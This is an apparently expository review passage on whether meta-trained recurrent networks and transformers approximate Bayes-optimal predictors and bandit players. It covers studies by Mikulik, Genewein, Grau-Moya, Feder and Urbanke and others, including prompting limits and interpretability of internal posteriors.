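Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, were the first to systematically test the theory that Ortega and colleagues had set out the year before. They trained recurrent networks on fourteen problems simple enough to have a known Bayes-optimal solution, then compared the networks' behavior and internal states with that solution. Ten were prediction tasks, and four were two-armed bandits, in which a player repeatedly chooses between two slot machines with unknown payoffs. The researchers fixed each prior in advance and drew the training tasks from it.

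### Forecasts

Each episode had a new task and lasted 20 steps. The observations were tosses of a coin, rolls of a three-sided die, draws from a bell curve with an unknown center, or draws from an exponential distribution (a common model of waiting times) with an unknown rate. These sources have conjugate priors, which keep the same form when Bayes' rule updates them, so the exact posterior is easy to compute. For example, a Beta(a, b) prior for a coin is equivalent to having already seen a heads and b tails before the first toss. After h heads and t tails, the forecast for heads is (a+h)/(a+b+h+t). Beta(1, 1) is the uniform prior, Beta(0.5, 0.5) favors strongly biased coins, and Beta(1, 5) favors coins that mostly land tails. After three heads and a tail, these priors give forecasts of 0.667, 0.7 and 0.4.

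Mikulik and colleagues trained LSTMs on log loss for ten million steps, with ten training runs per task, each from different random weights. They then ran 500 episodes and summed the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the Bayes forecast and the network's over the steps of each episode. The gap to Bayes is the average of this sum over episodes from the training distribution. The table gives the median over the ten runs. For the bandits, the measure is the difference in reward between the network and the Bayes solution.

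| Task | Prior | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin | Beta(1, 1) | 3.178 | 0.006 |
| Coin | Beta(0.5, 0.5) | 5.069 | 0.007 |
| Coin | Beta(1, 5) | 6.079 | 0.001 |
| Three-sided die | Dirichlet(1, 1, 1) | 3.755 | 0.005 |
| Three-sided die | Dirichlet(0.5, 0.5, 0.5) | 6.865 | 0.007 |
| Three-sided die | Dirichlet(1, 1, 0.1) | 9.204 | 0.006 |
| Bell curve | Normal(0, 1) | 9.849 | 0.014 |
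| Bell curve | Normal(1, 1) | 25.304 | 0.030 |
| Exponential | Gamma(1, 0.5) | 155.484 | 0.066 |
| Exponential | Gamma(5, 1) | 240.721 | 0.005 |
| Bandit, win or lose | Beta(1, 1) for both arms | 0.109 | 0.005 |
| Bandit, win or lose | Beta(2, 1) and Beta(1, 2) | 0.151 | 0.004 |
| Bandit, bell-curve payoffs | Normal(0, 1) | 0.415 | 0.010 |
| Bandit, bell-curve payoffs | Normal(0, 0.1) | 0.083 | 0.002 |

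For coins from the uniform prior, the gap fell from 3.178 to 0.006. If these scores use natural logarithms, as their size suggests, the trained network's loss per episode is about 0.009 bits higher than the Bayes predictor's, which is about 16 bits. This gap is small enough to rule out neighboring priors, since the exact Bayes predictor for Beta(0.5, 0.5) would have a gap of about 0.10 on the same coins, about 17 times the network's. The networks therefore learned the prior of their training distribution, not just a reasonable general rule for predicting from the number of heads.

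The ten runs for a task differed early in training and then approached the Bayes predictor along similar paths. They improved at different rates in different parts of the episode. The forecasts still followed the Bayes solution closely in sample episodes of 30 steps, ten more than in training.

### From forecasts to actions

A bandit player's choices determine which data the player gets, since an arm that nobody pulls reveals nothing. The derivation carries over all the same, with reward in place of log loss. Training maximizes average reward over tasks drawn from the prior, and the player cannot see which task it is in, so the best policy weighs every outcome by its posterior-weighted probability. The value of pulling arm a after a given past is

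`Q(a | past) = Σ_r P(r | past, a) · ( r + γ · max_b Q(b | past, a, r) )`

where r is the reward, γ is a discount on later rewards (0.95 in this study), and Q is zero once the episode is over. The Bayes-optimal player always picks the arm with the highest value. The maximum inside the brackets is the reason for exploring, because it counts the better choices that new information will allow later.

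Suppose one arm is known to give a reward of 1 with probability 0.55, and the other has an unknown probability drawn from the uniform prior. With one pull left, the known arm is better, at 0.55 against 0.5. With two pulls left and no discounting, using the known arm twice yields 1.10 on average. Trying the unknown arm first yields 0.5 on average from that pull. After a success, its expected reward rises to 0.667 and the player stays with it. After a failure, the player switches to the known arm. The expected total is 0.5 + ½ × 0.667 + ½ × 0.55, or 1.108, so exploring is slightly better. If the training distribution instead contained only arms with probabilities of 0.4 and 0.6, equally often, the unknown arm's average would still be 0.5, but one success would raise it only to 0.52. That is below 0.55, so exploring with two pulls left would lower the expected total. A Bayes-optimal agent therefore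 explores only as much as its training distribution and the remaining time make worthwhile.

Training with a different loss would produce a different strategy. Ortega and colleagues describe how to train a network on log loss to predict the actions of experts who know the true task. The network learns Thompson sampling, which picks each action with the posterior probability that the expert would choose it. This is optimal for predicting the expert but not for collecting reward. In the example, Thompson sampling would try the unknown arm with probability 0.45 even on the last pull, when there are no later pulls that could use the information.

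Training on reward is also harder than training on prediction. The examples depend on the agent's own policy, so the policy has to improve while the network is still learning what the outcomes imply. *Learning to reinforcement learn* (2016) had already shown that recurrent networks trained on bandits acquire strategies that depend on the training distribution. Mikulik and colleagues measured how close such strategies come to the optimum, using wider networks than they used for prediction and training them for 100 million steps.

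Solving the recursion directly is impractical for long games, so they used Gittins indices as the Bayes solution. An arm's index is roughly the guaranteed payment per pull that would be as attractive as continuing with that arm for as long as it seems worthwhile. As *RL²* (2016) explains, one can calculate each arm's index separately and pull the arm with the highest. At a discount of 0.95, an unpulled win-or-lose arm with a uniform prior has an index of about 0.76, which exceeds its expected payoff of 0.5 because the index includes the value of learning more about the arm.

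Training reduced the difference in reward by 95 to 98 percent. The paper's formula adds up rewards over an episode, but the numbers make sense only as averages per pull. On two uniform arms, a random player earns 0.5 per pull and a player who always knew the better arm would earn 0.667, so the untrained network's shortfall of 0.109 is large. The trained network's difference of 0.005 is about 0.1 wins over 20 pulls.

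Gittins indices are optimal only when play continues indefinitely with discounted rewards, so the comparison is slightly flawed. *A Simple Neural Attentive Meta-Learner* (2017) notes that a trained network can outperform them in short games by settling on an arm sooner. Mikulik and colleagues measured the absolute difference in reward, which would count such an improvement as an error. The flaw hardly matters at these sizes. Still, the bandit results show only that the agent nearly matches a very good player, which is slightly weaker than a match with the exact benchmark available for coins. The agent was also tested with the same reward it had in training, unlike some of the game-playing agents discussed later.

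### Does the network work like the Bayes solution inside?

Mikulik and colleagues treated the network and the Bayes solution as state machines so that they could compare their methods as well as their answers. A state machine has an internal state, a rule for changing it after each input, and a rule for producing an output. For a coin, the Bayes machine's state is the counts of heads and tails so far.

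One machine simulates another if the other's states can be translated consistently into its own. Translating a state and then feeding in a toss must give the same state as feeding in the toss and then translating, and the two machines' outputs must always agree. Two machines that simulate each other are computationally equivalent.

A machine that stores the entire sequence of tosses and forecasts from the counts makes the same forecasts as the Bayes machine. The Bayes machine simulates it, because every stored sequence translates into a pair of counts. The reverse simulation fails because the sequences heads-tails-heads and tails-heads-heads share one state in the Bayes machine but occupy two in the other, and the single state "two heads, one tail" cannot translate into both.

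The researchers could only test this approximately for real networks. They fed both machines the same inputs and reduced the network's state (64 numbers in prediction tasks, 512 in bandits) to the two to four directions in which it varied most. These directions covered 88 to 97 percent of the variation after training. They then trained a second neural network to learn the translation from 500 episodes and tested it on 500 new ones. They measured how far the translated states were from the true ones, and how much the outputs changed when one machine continued from a translated state.

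The Bayes machine simulated the trained networks well. For the uniform coin, forecasts made by translating the network's state into counts differed from the network's own by only 0.0006, compared with 0.16 before training. Translating in the other direction, from the Bayes machine's state to the network's, changed the forecasts by 0.030 for the coin and by 0.746 for one of the bell-curve tasks. Mikulik and colleagues suspect that the networks keep separate states for histories that the Bayes machine merges, as in the example above. Log loss does not penalize such redundant states.

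The bandit results are worse than the paper's summary suggests. Translating the Bayes state into the trained network's memory changed reward by 0.104 per pull in the uniform bandit and by 0.430 in a bell-curve bandit. These changes are about as large as an untrained network's shortfall. The procedure may be partly responsible, because it filled in at most four directions of a 512-number state and set the rest to their averages. Even so, the title's claim that the agents "implement" Bayes-optimal agents has much weaker support here than the claim that they behave like them.

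In the bandit tasks, the states of untrained networks translated into Bayes states about as well as those of trained networks, which further complicates the test. This is probably a reservoir effect. A large recurrent network with random weights tends to map each history to a different state, so its state is a nearly complete record of the past, and a flexible enough translator can read the counts from it. Decoding a posterior from a network's activations is therefore poor evidence that the network uses it. Outputs are more informative, and the untrained networks' outputs were poor.

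The published NeurIPS reviews of *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (2020) raise several of these doubts. One reviewer wondered whether the translator's flexibility explained the results. Another asked why anyone would expect networks to be anything but Bayes-optimal on such easy problems, and wanted to see alternatives that the experiments could exclude. The same reviewer suspected that the surplus states might reflect accidental patterns in the training data and cause errors on new kinds of tasks, which the study did not test. A third called the amount of training "eye-watering" for such simple functions and denied that success on a two-armed bandit is evidence about complex agents.

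The forecasts still match closely despite these objections, but the objections limit how far the match extends. The comparison with a neighboring prior partly answers the demand for alternatives. The experiment supplements the theory with evidence that ordinary training gets close to the optimum on these fourteen tasks.

The published paper also includes agents that should fail because they have no internal memory and receive only a window of the most recent steps. They resemble a control that a reviewer had requested. With a short window, performance dropped sharply. A window as long as the episode restored almost all of the lost performance for the dice and for one bell-curve task, but on other tasks performance leveled off below the LSTM's. The network therefore needs access to the full history and must also learn to summarize it.

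### Sources that change over time

Predicting tosses of a coin with a fixed bias requires only the counts of heads and tails. In 2023, Genewein and colleagues tested a harder problem, in which the bias changes at moments the predictor never observes. After twenty heads followed by three tails, the rule for a fixed coin with a uniform prior still gives heads a probability of 0.84. But if the bias can change, it may have changed just before the three tails, which would make the twenty heads irrelevant. A Bayes predictor has to weigh every possible placement of the changes. A sequence of 256 tosses has 255 places where a change could occur, and so 2²⁵⁵ possible placements.

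For certain priors over the changes, some algorithms can still compute the exact answer. Partition Tree Weighting (PTW) uses a prior that puts a change at the midpoint of the sequence with probability 1/2, then applies the same rule recursively to each half. Another algorithm, LIN, averages over all placements of the changes under a different prior. Genewein and colleagues generated training data from each prior and trained plain recurrent networks, LSTMs, transformers, and recurrent networks with an added memory stack.

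The best of ten runs came close to the exact predictor for every type of network, although the plain recurrent network was slightly worse on PTW data. On LIN data, every run of every type matched LIN almost exactly. LIN also predicts PTW data well, but the LSTM trained on that data reached PTW's lower loss, which favors PTW over LIN as a description of what it learned. When the changes came at fixed intervals, the networks learned the schedule and did as well as a predictor that knew when each change occurred.

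Genewein and colleagues then tested the networks on sequences whose segment lengths came from a uniform distribution, which matches neither the LIN prior nor the PTW prior. Networks trained on LIN data did about as well as LIN itself, so the Bayesian description also predicted their losses outside the training distribution. Networks trained on PTW data were slightly more robust than PTW itself, and those that had matched PTW most closely in training tended to be the least robust, because they had also acquired more of its dependence on its prior.

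*Predictive Coding Enhances Meta-RL To Achieve Interpretable Bayes-Optimal Belief Representation* (Kuo, Dabney and colleagues, 2025) extended the simulation test to agents in changing environments. Agents trained on reward alone approached the optimal reward in the classic bandit, in three bandits whose arms switched between hidden states, and in easier versions of the Tiger problem. In the Tiger problem, an agent must choose between a door that hides a treasure and one that hides a tiger, and can give up some reward to listen for unreliable clues first. As in the 2020 study, the states of the agents' recurrent layers were not equivalent to the Bayes states.

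These agents failed on two tasks. One was a version of Tiger in which the animal moves and the clues are least reliable. The other was a bandit with eleven arms, where one of the first ten pays 5 and the other nine pay 1. The eleventh pays at most 1, but its exact payoff identifies the arm that pays 5. A random pull among the first ten earns 1.4 on average, so pulling the eleventh first gives up less than one unit and lets every later pull earn 5. The trained agents learned to pull the eleventh arm but did not consistently use the information it gave them.

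Kuo and colleagues got near-optimal play on both tasks by training the memory to predict the next observation and reward, and training only the choice of action to maximize reward. A very similar network could therefore implement the Bayes-optimal policy, and the earlier training had failed to converge to it. This suggests that agents trained only on reward are less likely to reach the Bayes solution than predictors trained on log loss, at least when they must give up reward now for information they will use later.

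Prediction also improved transfer. Agents trained on a moving-tiger task with clues that were right 70 percent of the time were tested with clues that were right 80 percent of the time. Those with the predictive component scored −15.9 on average, against −25.6 for those without it. This fits the reviewer's suspicion that a network's internal states matter on new tasks. However, the agents without the component seem to have been already worse on the training task, so the test does not isolate the effect of internal states.

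### Neutral toward risk and ambiguity

An agent that maximizes expected reward compares options only by their average reward. *Beyond Bayes-optimality* (Grau-Moya, Delétang et al., 2022) illustrates this with boxes of ten marbles, where a green marble is worth 1, a red one −1 and a white one 0. A box of ten white marbles and a box of five green and five red both have an average value of zero, so a Bayes-optimal agent has no preference between them, whereas a risk-averse person takes the white box. This risk neutrality applies to the reward that the trainer supplies, so a Bayes-optimal agent will be cautious about money if the trainer makes each extra dollar worth less reward than the last.

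Bayes-optimal agents are also neutral toward ambiguity, meaning uncertainty about the odds themselves. Suppose some marbles are blue and the agent hasn't been told what they are worth. If its prior makes −1, 0 and 1 equally likely, it values a blue marble at zero, the same as a white one. Many people would avoid the blue marbles, and Daniel Ellsberg argued in 1961 that no single prior can account for such choices. Take one urn with equal numbers of red and green marbles and another with unknown proportions. People tend to prefer the known urn when green wins, which would imply that they expect fewer greens than reds in the unknown one. They should then prefer the unknown urn when red wins, but they choose the known one again. Both choices fit a rule of keeping several priors and judging each option by the prior that gives it the lowest expected value.

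Grau-Moya and colleagues produced risk-sensitive agents by changing the experience the agents learned from, without changing the learning algorithm. During training, the environment multiplied the normal probability of each outcome o by e^(βV(o)), where V(o) was the agent's own estimate of the outcome's value, and then rescaled the probabilities to sum to one. When outcomes depend on chance, a negative β makes the worse ones more likely. For the box of five green and five red marbles and β = −1, the chance of green falls from 0.5 to 0.12 and the average payoff from zero to −0.76, while the white box still pays zero. For small β, the learned value is approximately the mean reward plus β times the reward's variance.

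In tests with ordinary odds, agents trained with β = −1 chose the urn with a certain payoff most of the time. Agents trained with higher values of β gambled more, especially on urns with widely varying payoffs. At β = 0 the agents were close to risk-neutral, and Grau-Moya and colleagues suspect that the remaining deviation came from noise in training or the known tendency of such algorithms to overestimate values.

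They describe the altered agents as no longer Bayes-optimal, which is true relative to the ordinary odds. But gambles turned out badly in the agents' own experience, and maximizing reward under those conditions would produce the same caution. The experiment therefore supports the view that the training distribution determines behavior, and it offers a practical way to make an agent cautious.

To study ambiguity, the researchers trained twenty agents separately on red, white and green marbles, and all twenty learned much the same values for these colors. Training does not fix the value of a new color, which lies outside the support of the training distribution, so the agents' estimates for it differ because their initial weights did. Another network received only the average and spread of the twenty estimates, and learned to choose between urns that also contained blue marbles, a color the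 twenty agents had not been trained on. It then avoided urns with yellow marbles, which were new to all the networks, if blue marbles had reduced its reward, and preferred them if blue had brought high reward. Agents that collected marbles in a small grid world showed the same pattern with gray ones. The network that received the estimates had in effect learned a prior about unfamiliar things, from experience in which disagreement among the twenty agents went with low or high reward.

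## Transformers on sources outside their training family

A network needs only the counts of heads and tails to predict a coin with a fixed bias. In richer sources, what has followed one symbol can be evidence about what will follow another, so a good predictor has to learn how the parts of a source are related. *Learning Source Structure*, by Feder and Urbanke (October 2026), tests whether transformers learn such relations. The sources are artificial, so one can still calculate the Bayes predictor from the source family and prior. Feder and Urbanke tested the trained networks under conditions that training had not prepared them for, and compared their predictions with the Bayes predictor's under the same conditions.

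### Sources whose parts share structure

Apart from coins, the sources are Markov chains, in which the probabilities for the next symbol depend only on the current one. A table describes each chain, with one row of next-symbol probabilities for each current symbol. Every sequence comes from a newly drawn table, so memorizing tables is useless, and the network can learn only how the rows of a table tend to be related. Learning this helps because a sequence has about a thousand symbols, too few to estimate well the 64 × 63 = 4,032 free numbers in a table for 64 symbols.

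In the product source, each symbol stands for a pair, say one of eight colors and one of eight shapes, and color and shape follow separate chains. A predictor that exploits this must estimate two small tables with 112 free numbers in all. The easy version uses the same code to link pairs to symbols in every sequence. The hard version has two colors and eight shapes, and each sequence has its own hidden code, so the predictor must work out which of the 16 symbols share a color or a shape. The Bayes predictor averages over all 259,459,200 possible codes, counting codes as the same if they differ only in how the colors and shapes are named.

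In the shared-base source, each sequence has a new popularity distribution over 64 symbols. Each row of the table is this distribution multiplied by the row's own random factors. A setting L, from 0 to 8, controls how much these factors distort the distribution. At L = 0 all rows are identical, and as L grows each row concentrates on a few symbols. The uniform-base source is a control in which all symbols are equally popular, so one row contains almost no information about the others.

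The table shows the networks' gap to Bayes in bits on the next symbol. Ranges cover several source settings, and pairs of numbers are from two training runs. The eight-layer networks were trained on 25.6 million sequences and the others on 6.4 million.

| Source | Shared structure | Symbols seen | 2 layers | 4 layers | 8 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product, fixed code | Visible | 1,024 | 0.004–0.009 | 0.001–0.006 | – |
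| Uniform base | Visible | 1,024 | 0.024–0.068 | 0.00003–0.028 | – |
| Product, secret code | Hidden | 1,024 | 0.105, 0.096 | 0.071, 0.037 | 0.0024, 0.0018 |
| Shared base, L = 0 | Hidden | 64 | 0.217, 0.220 | 0.040, 0.029 | 0.0065, 0.0034 |

Two layers were not enough for the secret code. After 1,024 symbols, the two-layer networks lost 0.143 and 0.134 bits more per symbol than a predictor that knows the source. The Bayes predictor lost only 0.038 bits more, and a Bayes predictor that ignores the pairing lost 0.124 bits more, so by this measure the small networks gained nothing from the hidden structure. Training one of them on four times as many sequences reduced its gap to the Bayes predictor only from 0.105 to 0.091 bits, so its size was probably the obstacle. The eight-layer networks nearly closed the gap, but they were also wider and followed a different training schedule, so depth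 may not fully explain the improvement. Their gap was largest after about 256 symbols, at 0.022 to 0.025 bits. At that point many codes have been ruled out but several remain possible, and Feder and Urbanke suggest that averaging over the remaining codes is the hardest part to imitate.

The Bayes predictor also forecast how fast the networks would learn within a sequence. For the product source with a fixed code, Feder and Urbanke chose three levels of excess loss and saved the Bayes forecasts for new sequences before running the two-layer network. The network reached the chosen level at the same tested length as the Bayes predictor in six of twelve comparisons and needed about 20 percent more symbols in the other six.

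### Scrambled labels

Two of four further tests use sequences from outside the training family, made by scrambling the labels or by changing the source partway through. These sequences have positive probability in training, but no task in the family describes them, as with the fair coin given to the two-coin predictor. The other two tests, on symbols that appear for the first time and on copying, use sequences from inside the family.

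For the scrambling test, Feder and Urbanke took a network trained on the product source with a fixed code and randomly reassigned the 64 labels, keeping the new assignment throughout the sequence. The source is as predictable as before. But when the labels are read using the training code, the apparent next color depends on both the current shape and the current color. The Bayes predictor cannot represent this dependence because its prior contains only separate chains.

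The resulting loss follows from the entropies. Let u and v be the color and shape that the training code assigns to the current label, and u′ and v′ those it assigns to the next one. The Bayes predictor's forecast is always a product, A(u′|u) · B(v′|v), so its average log loss has two separate parts:

`E[ −log A(u′|u) ] + E[ −log B(v′|v) ]`

As in the general derivation, log loss is lowest when the forecast matches the actual frequencies. The best A is therefore the frequency with which u′ follows u, and the loss of this part is then the conditional entropy H(U′|U), the average unpredictability of the next color given the current one. The best B gives H(V′|V) in the same way. With enough data, the posterior settles on this pair of chains, since they fit better than any other pair. A predictor that knew the scrambled source would lose only H(U′,V′|U,V), so the excess loss approaches

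`R = H(U′|U) + H(V′|V) − H(U′,V′|U,V)`

Without scrambling, the two chains are separate, so the entropies cancel and R is zero. For scrambled sources with L = 4 in both chains, the first two entropies sum to 5.345 bits on average and the third is 3.108 bits, so R is 2.237 bits. Guessing uniformly among the 64 labels gives a loss of 6 bits. The Bayes predictor therefore improves on guessing by only 0.66 bits, when an improvement of 2.89 bits is possible.

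After 1,024 symbols, the two-layer transformer's excess loss was 2.309 bits. The predicted 2.237 bits is the limit for infinitely long sequences, and the Bayes predictor was also above it, at 2.299, so most of the difference comes from the finite length of the test. For L = 1, the limit was 0.966 bits, the Bayes predictor reached 1.039 and the transformer reached 1.040. The transformers matched the Bayes predictor less closely early in the sequence. After 32 symbols at L = 4, the two-layer network was 0.209 bits worse than the Bayes predictor, and two four-layer networks were about 0.06 bits worse.

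This is strong evidence that the network had learned the prior, because a plausible alternative, a predictor that only counted which label follows which, would eventually learn the scrambled source and predict it almost optimally.

### A change of rules

In another test, the product source switched after 256 symbols to a new transition table for color, or to new tables for both color and shape, with no signal to the predictors. The Bayes predictor assumes that sources never change, so it continues to treat symbols from before the switch as evidence about the new table. Its forecast and the true probabilities are both products of a color term and a shape term, so its excess loss is the sum of a color part and a shape part. Replacing both tables should therefore add twice as much loss as replacing one.

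After 1,024 symbols at L = 4, one new table had raised the transformer's excess loss by 0.1725 bits, and two had raised it by 0.350, close to the 0.345 that doubling predicts. Feder and Urbanke overstate this result by listing 0.345 among the quantities that the source family and prior fix in advance. Only the factor of two comes from the family, while the 0.1725 was measured on the same network. Feder and Urbanke also point out that any predictor that handles color and shape separately and in the same way would show the doubling. The total excess loss is a better test, and the agreement was just as close. With two new tables, the total was 0.416 bits for the transformer and 0.417 for the Bayes predictor.

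### New symbols and copying

When a symbol appears for the first time in a sequence, the sequence contains no earlier example of what follows it. In the shared-base source, a predictor can still do better than a uniform guess, because the other rows contain evidence about which symbols are popular. At L = 1, after 64 symbols, the Bayes predictor saved 0.799 bits over a uniform guess in this situation, and an eight-layer transformer saved 0.793. In the uniform-base source, the Bayes predictor guesses uniformly, and the loss of a transformer trained on that source was within 0.0005 bits of a uniform guess.

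A simpler strategy would be to predict each symbol from how often it has occurred. In the uniform-base source, this is 0.337 bits worse than a uniform guess, because it treats chance differences in frequency as evidence that some symbols are more likely. In the shared-base source at L = 8, counting was 0.211 bits worse than the Bayes predictor, while the transformer was only 0.012 bits worse. A symbol may be frequent there because one common symbol nearly always leads to it, which implies little about what follows a new symbol. The transformers were therefore more selective than counting, using evidence from other rows only when their training family made it informative.

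In the copying test, when a symbol recurs, a predictor can raise the probability of whatever followed it last time. This doesn't help at L = 0, where all rows are identical, but it does when each row gives high probability to different symbols. To measure the benefit of using order, Feder and Urbanke trained a second network on the same sequences with their symbols shuffled, which preserves the frequencies but removes any link between a symbol and its successor. They then measured how much better the network trained on ordered sequences predicts ordinary sequences than the one trained on shuffled sequences. They likewise compared the Bayes predictor with a version that uses only frequencies.

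At L = 3, after 64 symbols, the benefit was 0.262 bits for the Bayes predictor and 0.263 for the transformer. At L = 0 both had a small loss instead, because a predictor that is not given L has to allow for the possibility that order matters. After 32 symbols at L = 0, this loss was 0.031 bits for the Bayes predictor and about twice as large for the two transformers, at 0.067 and 0.061. The experiment covered only L = 0, 2 and 3, so it shows only that copying starts to help at some L above 0 and no higher than 2.

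### Where a network left the Bayes predictor

In a harsher test of how far the learned rule extends, Feder and Urbanke trained a transformer on the two-coin prior, with biases of 0.2 and 0.8, and tested it on a coin with a bias of 0.4. The Bayes predictor soon puts nearly all its weight on the 0.2 coin, and its excess loss approaches 0.151 bits per toss. The transformer's excess loss after 256 tosses was 0.130 bits per toss, so departing from the Bayes predictor slightly improved its predictions on this coin.

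The transformer differed more from the Bayes predictor when the bias jumped from 0.2 to 0.8 after 128 tosses. The early tails outweigh the new heads until about toss 256, and for most of that time the Bayes predictor confidently forecasts the wrong coin, which adds about 1.2 bits per toss to its loss. The transformer also adapted late, but at toss 228 its loss was 0.174 bits lower than the Bayes predictor's. Like long runs of fair tosses, such mixed sequences are too rare in training on these two coins for the training loss to constrain the forecasts much. The transformer roughly extended the Bayesian rule to them, but its errors were far larger than on ordinary sequences, where its total gap from the Bayes predictor over 256 tosses was about 0.002 bits.

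A network trained on the uniform prior stayed within 0.009 bits of its Bayes predictor in the same tests. The uniform prior covers every coin bias, so a record with any proportion of heads is an ordinary training input.

### What a prompt can reach

More data from the scrambled source cannot correct the Bayes predictor, since no task in its prior fits. Prompts are also data, and they have a similar limit. In their 2025 prompting study, Genewein and colleagues showed that a prompt to an ideal Bayes predictor can change only the posterior, so it can shift weight among the tasks in the training prior but cannot add new ones. Reaching any other task requires changing the network's weights.

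A prompt can make a trained network predict as if for a single task that its prior covers, but only a long prompt keeps the forecast steady as new data arrive. For example, if a network was trained on coins whose biases were drawn uniformly and the target coin has a bias of 0.2, a prompt of one head in eight tosses gives a forecast of exactly 2/10. One more head moves the forecast to 3/11, or about 0.27. A prompt of 19 heads in 98 tosses also gives 0.2, but one more head moves that forecast only to 0.208.

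From a uniform prior, no prompt can reach an even mixture of coins with biases 0.2 and 0.8, because the posterior always has a single peak. The proof is short. Apart from a constant, the logarithm of the posterior density after h heads and t tails is

`log P(θ) + h · log θ + t · log(1 − θ)`

Under a uniform prior, the first term is constant and the other two are concave (they curve downward everywhere). Their sum is also concave, so it cannot have the mixture's two peaks. The posterior also cannot match the mixture's variance. After n tosses, the posterior variance of the bias is at most 1/(4(n+3)). This bound is 0.083 before the first toss and shrinks with each toss, so no posterior the predictor can have is as spread out as the target mixture, whose variance is 0.09.

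A source can also differ in kind from those in the training family. Suppose a predictor trained only on coins that each have a fixed bias is given flips from a coin that strictly alternates between heads and tails. Its forecasts depend only on the counts of heads and tails, so they stay near one half however long the prompt is.

Whether a prompt can make a predictor match a mixture depends on the prior. If the prior consists of two coins with biases of one third and two thirds, a prompt with equal numbers of heads and tails leaves both equally probable. Genewein and colleagues also construct larger families that escape the limit. In one, each source begins with a program that describes a mixture and then generates data from it, so the program works as a prompt. In another, each source restarts repeatedly, drawing a new coin from the same mixture each time, and a prompt made of many such stretches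 reveals the mixture. Solomonoff's predictor, an idealized Bayesian that averages over all computable sources, includes sources of the second kind. A prompt can therefore steer it toward any computable target, but the prompt may have to be very long, and whether short prompts would suffice is an open problem. Text written by people often contains a description of a task followed by its execution, so the limit may constrain a language model much less than a network trained on coins.

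Most prompts narrow the posterior, but an unusual one can widen it, as ten heads in a row did in the earlier example of a rare two-headed coin.

In the experiments of Genewein and colleagues, neither real tosses nor soft prefixes could adapt the networks to the two-coin mixture, even when the soft prefixes were lengthened from 6 vectors to 25. The theory does not cover soft prefixes, so their failure is an additional finding. Retraining succeeded, and it did not have to involve all the weights. Adding small trainable matrices to the attention weights was enough for the transformer, and retraining only the input and output layers was sometimes enough for the LSTM.

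An untrained transformer with a soft prefix made near-optimal forecasts for the two-coin mixture, but its performance fell quickly on sequences longer than the 50 tosses used to tune the prefix. The same method hardly helped an untrained LSTM. The two architectures had behaved almost identically after training, which had pushed both toward the same predictor.

### Posteriors inside the network

All these comparisons concern forecasts. Feder and Urbanke write that "Agreement in loss does not establish posterior computation", and other researchers have looked for such a computation inside transformers.

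Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025), in *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention*, make the boldest claim, that small transformers perform exact Bayesian inference. In one of their tasks, the network sees examples of a random one-to-one mapping among 20 symbols and must predict the output for a new input. The Bayes predictor gives equal probability to every output that has not yet appeared. There are about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ such mappings, too many to memorize. Another task uses hidden Markov models, in which an unseen state changes at random and each state emits symbols with its own probabilities. The input begins with a description of these probabilities, so the network must update its forecasts correctly but needs no prior over sources.

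Agarwal and colleagues mainly compared the entropy of each forecast with the entropy of the exact Bayesian answer. The average error was 0.003 bits for the mappings and 0.000075 bits for the hidden Markov models. The error on the hidden Markov models rose to 0.029 bits when sequences were two and a half times as long as those in training. Two different forecasts can have the same entropy, so they also compared the full distributions, which were close. However, another transformer of about the same size, used to compare architectures, had an error of 0.049 bits on the hidden Markov models, about 650 times the first transformer's 0.000075 bits. The near-perfect figure therefore depends heavily on the details of the network and its training.

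In the same comparison, architectures trained with the same loss performed very differently. Mamba, a network that updates a running state and lets the current input control what it keeps, had an error of 0.024 bits on the hidden Markov models. An LSTM had an error of 0.411 bits, no better than a network with no memory mechanism, although it had done as well as the others on the mappings. On a task that required looking up a stored pair by its cue, the transformer was right every time, Mamba 97.8 percent of the time and the LSTM almost never.

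The evidence about the internal computation is weaker. Removing any one layer from the mapping network raised its error more than tenfold. Disabling attention in the top two layers of the hidden Markov network did little harm at the training length but raised the error to 1.79 bits on the longest sequences. Such experiments show that a part is necessary but not what it computes. The researchers also found that the network's attention outputs lay along a curve ordered by the uncertainty of the exact posterior. But as the 2020 bandit experiments showed, such a match does not prove that the network uses the information. Agarwal and colleagues describe their claim as "a statement about the input-output function the transformer computes", and the claim is well supported on that reading.

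*Markovian Circuit Tracing* (2026) proposes a stricter standard. An internal state that supposedly represents a belief must correctly predict how the states change on new data, and altering it must change the output in the expected way. Its benchmark also includes an untrained transformer as a control.

Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, derived what the internal computation should look like and then checked it. They trained one-layer transformers on hidden Markov models with three states and three symbols. Bayes' rule updates a belief step by step, each time starting from the previous result, whereas attention processes all earlier symbols at once and adds up their contributions. The closest a sum can come to the belief in a state s is

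`P(s) + Σ_k [ P(s | symbol seen k steps ago) − P(s) ]`

where each earlier symbol adds its own correction, regardless of the others. This is not Bayes' rule. Under the two-coin prior, a single head raises the probability of the 0.8 coin from 0.5 to 0.8, a correction of 0.3. Three heads would bring the sum to 1.4, which is not a probability, while the correct posterior is 64/65. In the trained networks, the activations after attention resembled the pattern that the sum predicts. The feed-forward layer, which processes each position separately, then bent this pattern into the shape of the exact Bayesian beliefs.

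The theory also predicted that networks with a single attention head would fail on sources whose hidden state usually changes at every step. For these sources, evidence that the system was in a certain state one step ago is evidence against that state now, so the corrections have to alternate in sign. A single head cannot produce this pattern because its attention weights are never negative. Networks with one head did perform worse on such sources, and adding a second head solved the problem. Piotrowski and colleagues can therefore explain much of how these networks reach Bayesian answers, although they do not fully explain the feed-forward step.

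The best evidence that a network uses an internal posterior comes from an experiment that altered that posterior. Mohammadpour and Franke (2026), in *Small transformers track Bayesian evidence for latent common causes*, trained 45 transformers with 4,051 parameters each. The data came in groups of three symbols, one for a cause and two for its effects, in random order. The cause and effects each had two possible values. The probability that an effect matched its cause was 0.7, 0.8 or 0.9, depending on which of three sets the symbols came from. At 0.8, one effect makes the matching value of the cause 4 times as likely as the other value, and two effects that agree make it 16 times as likely. For one set of symbols in each network, training never included predicting the cause from both effects.

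In the activations after the attention step, Mohammadpour and Franke found a direction that indicated which cause the evidence favored. They shifted the activations along this direction and measured the changes in the network's forecasts of the cause and of the effect that had not yet appeared. Bayes' rule determines how these forecasts should change together. If an effect matches its cause with probability 0.8, raising the probability of a cause to 0.8 must raise that of a matching effect to 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. The forecasts moved together approximately as the rule requires. The networks therefore contain a quantity that acts as a belief about the cause, which matching outputs alone could not show.

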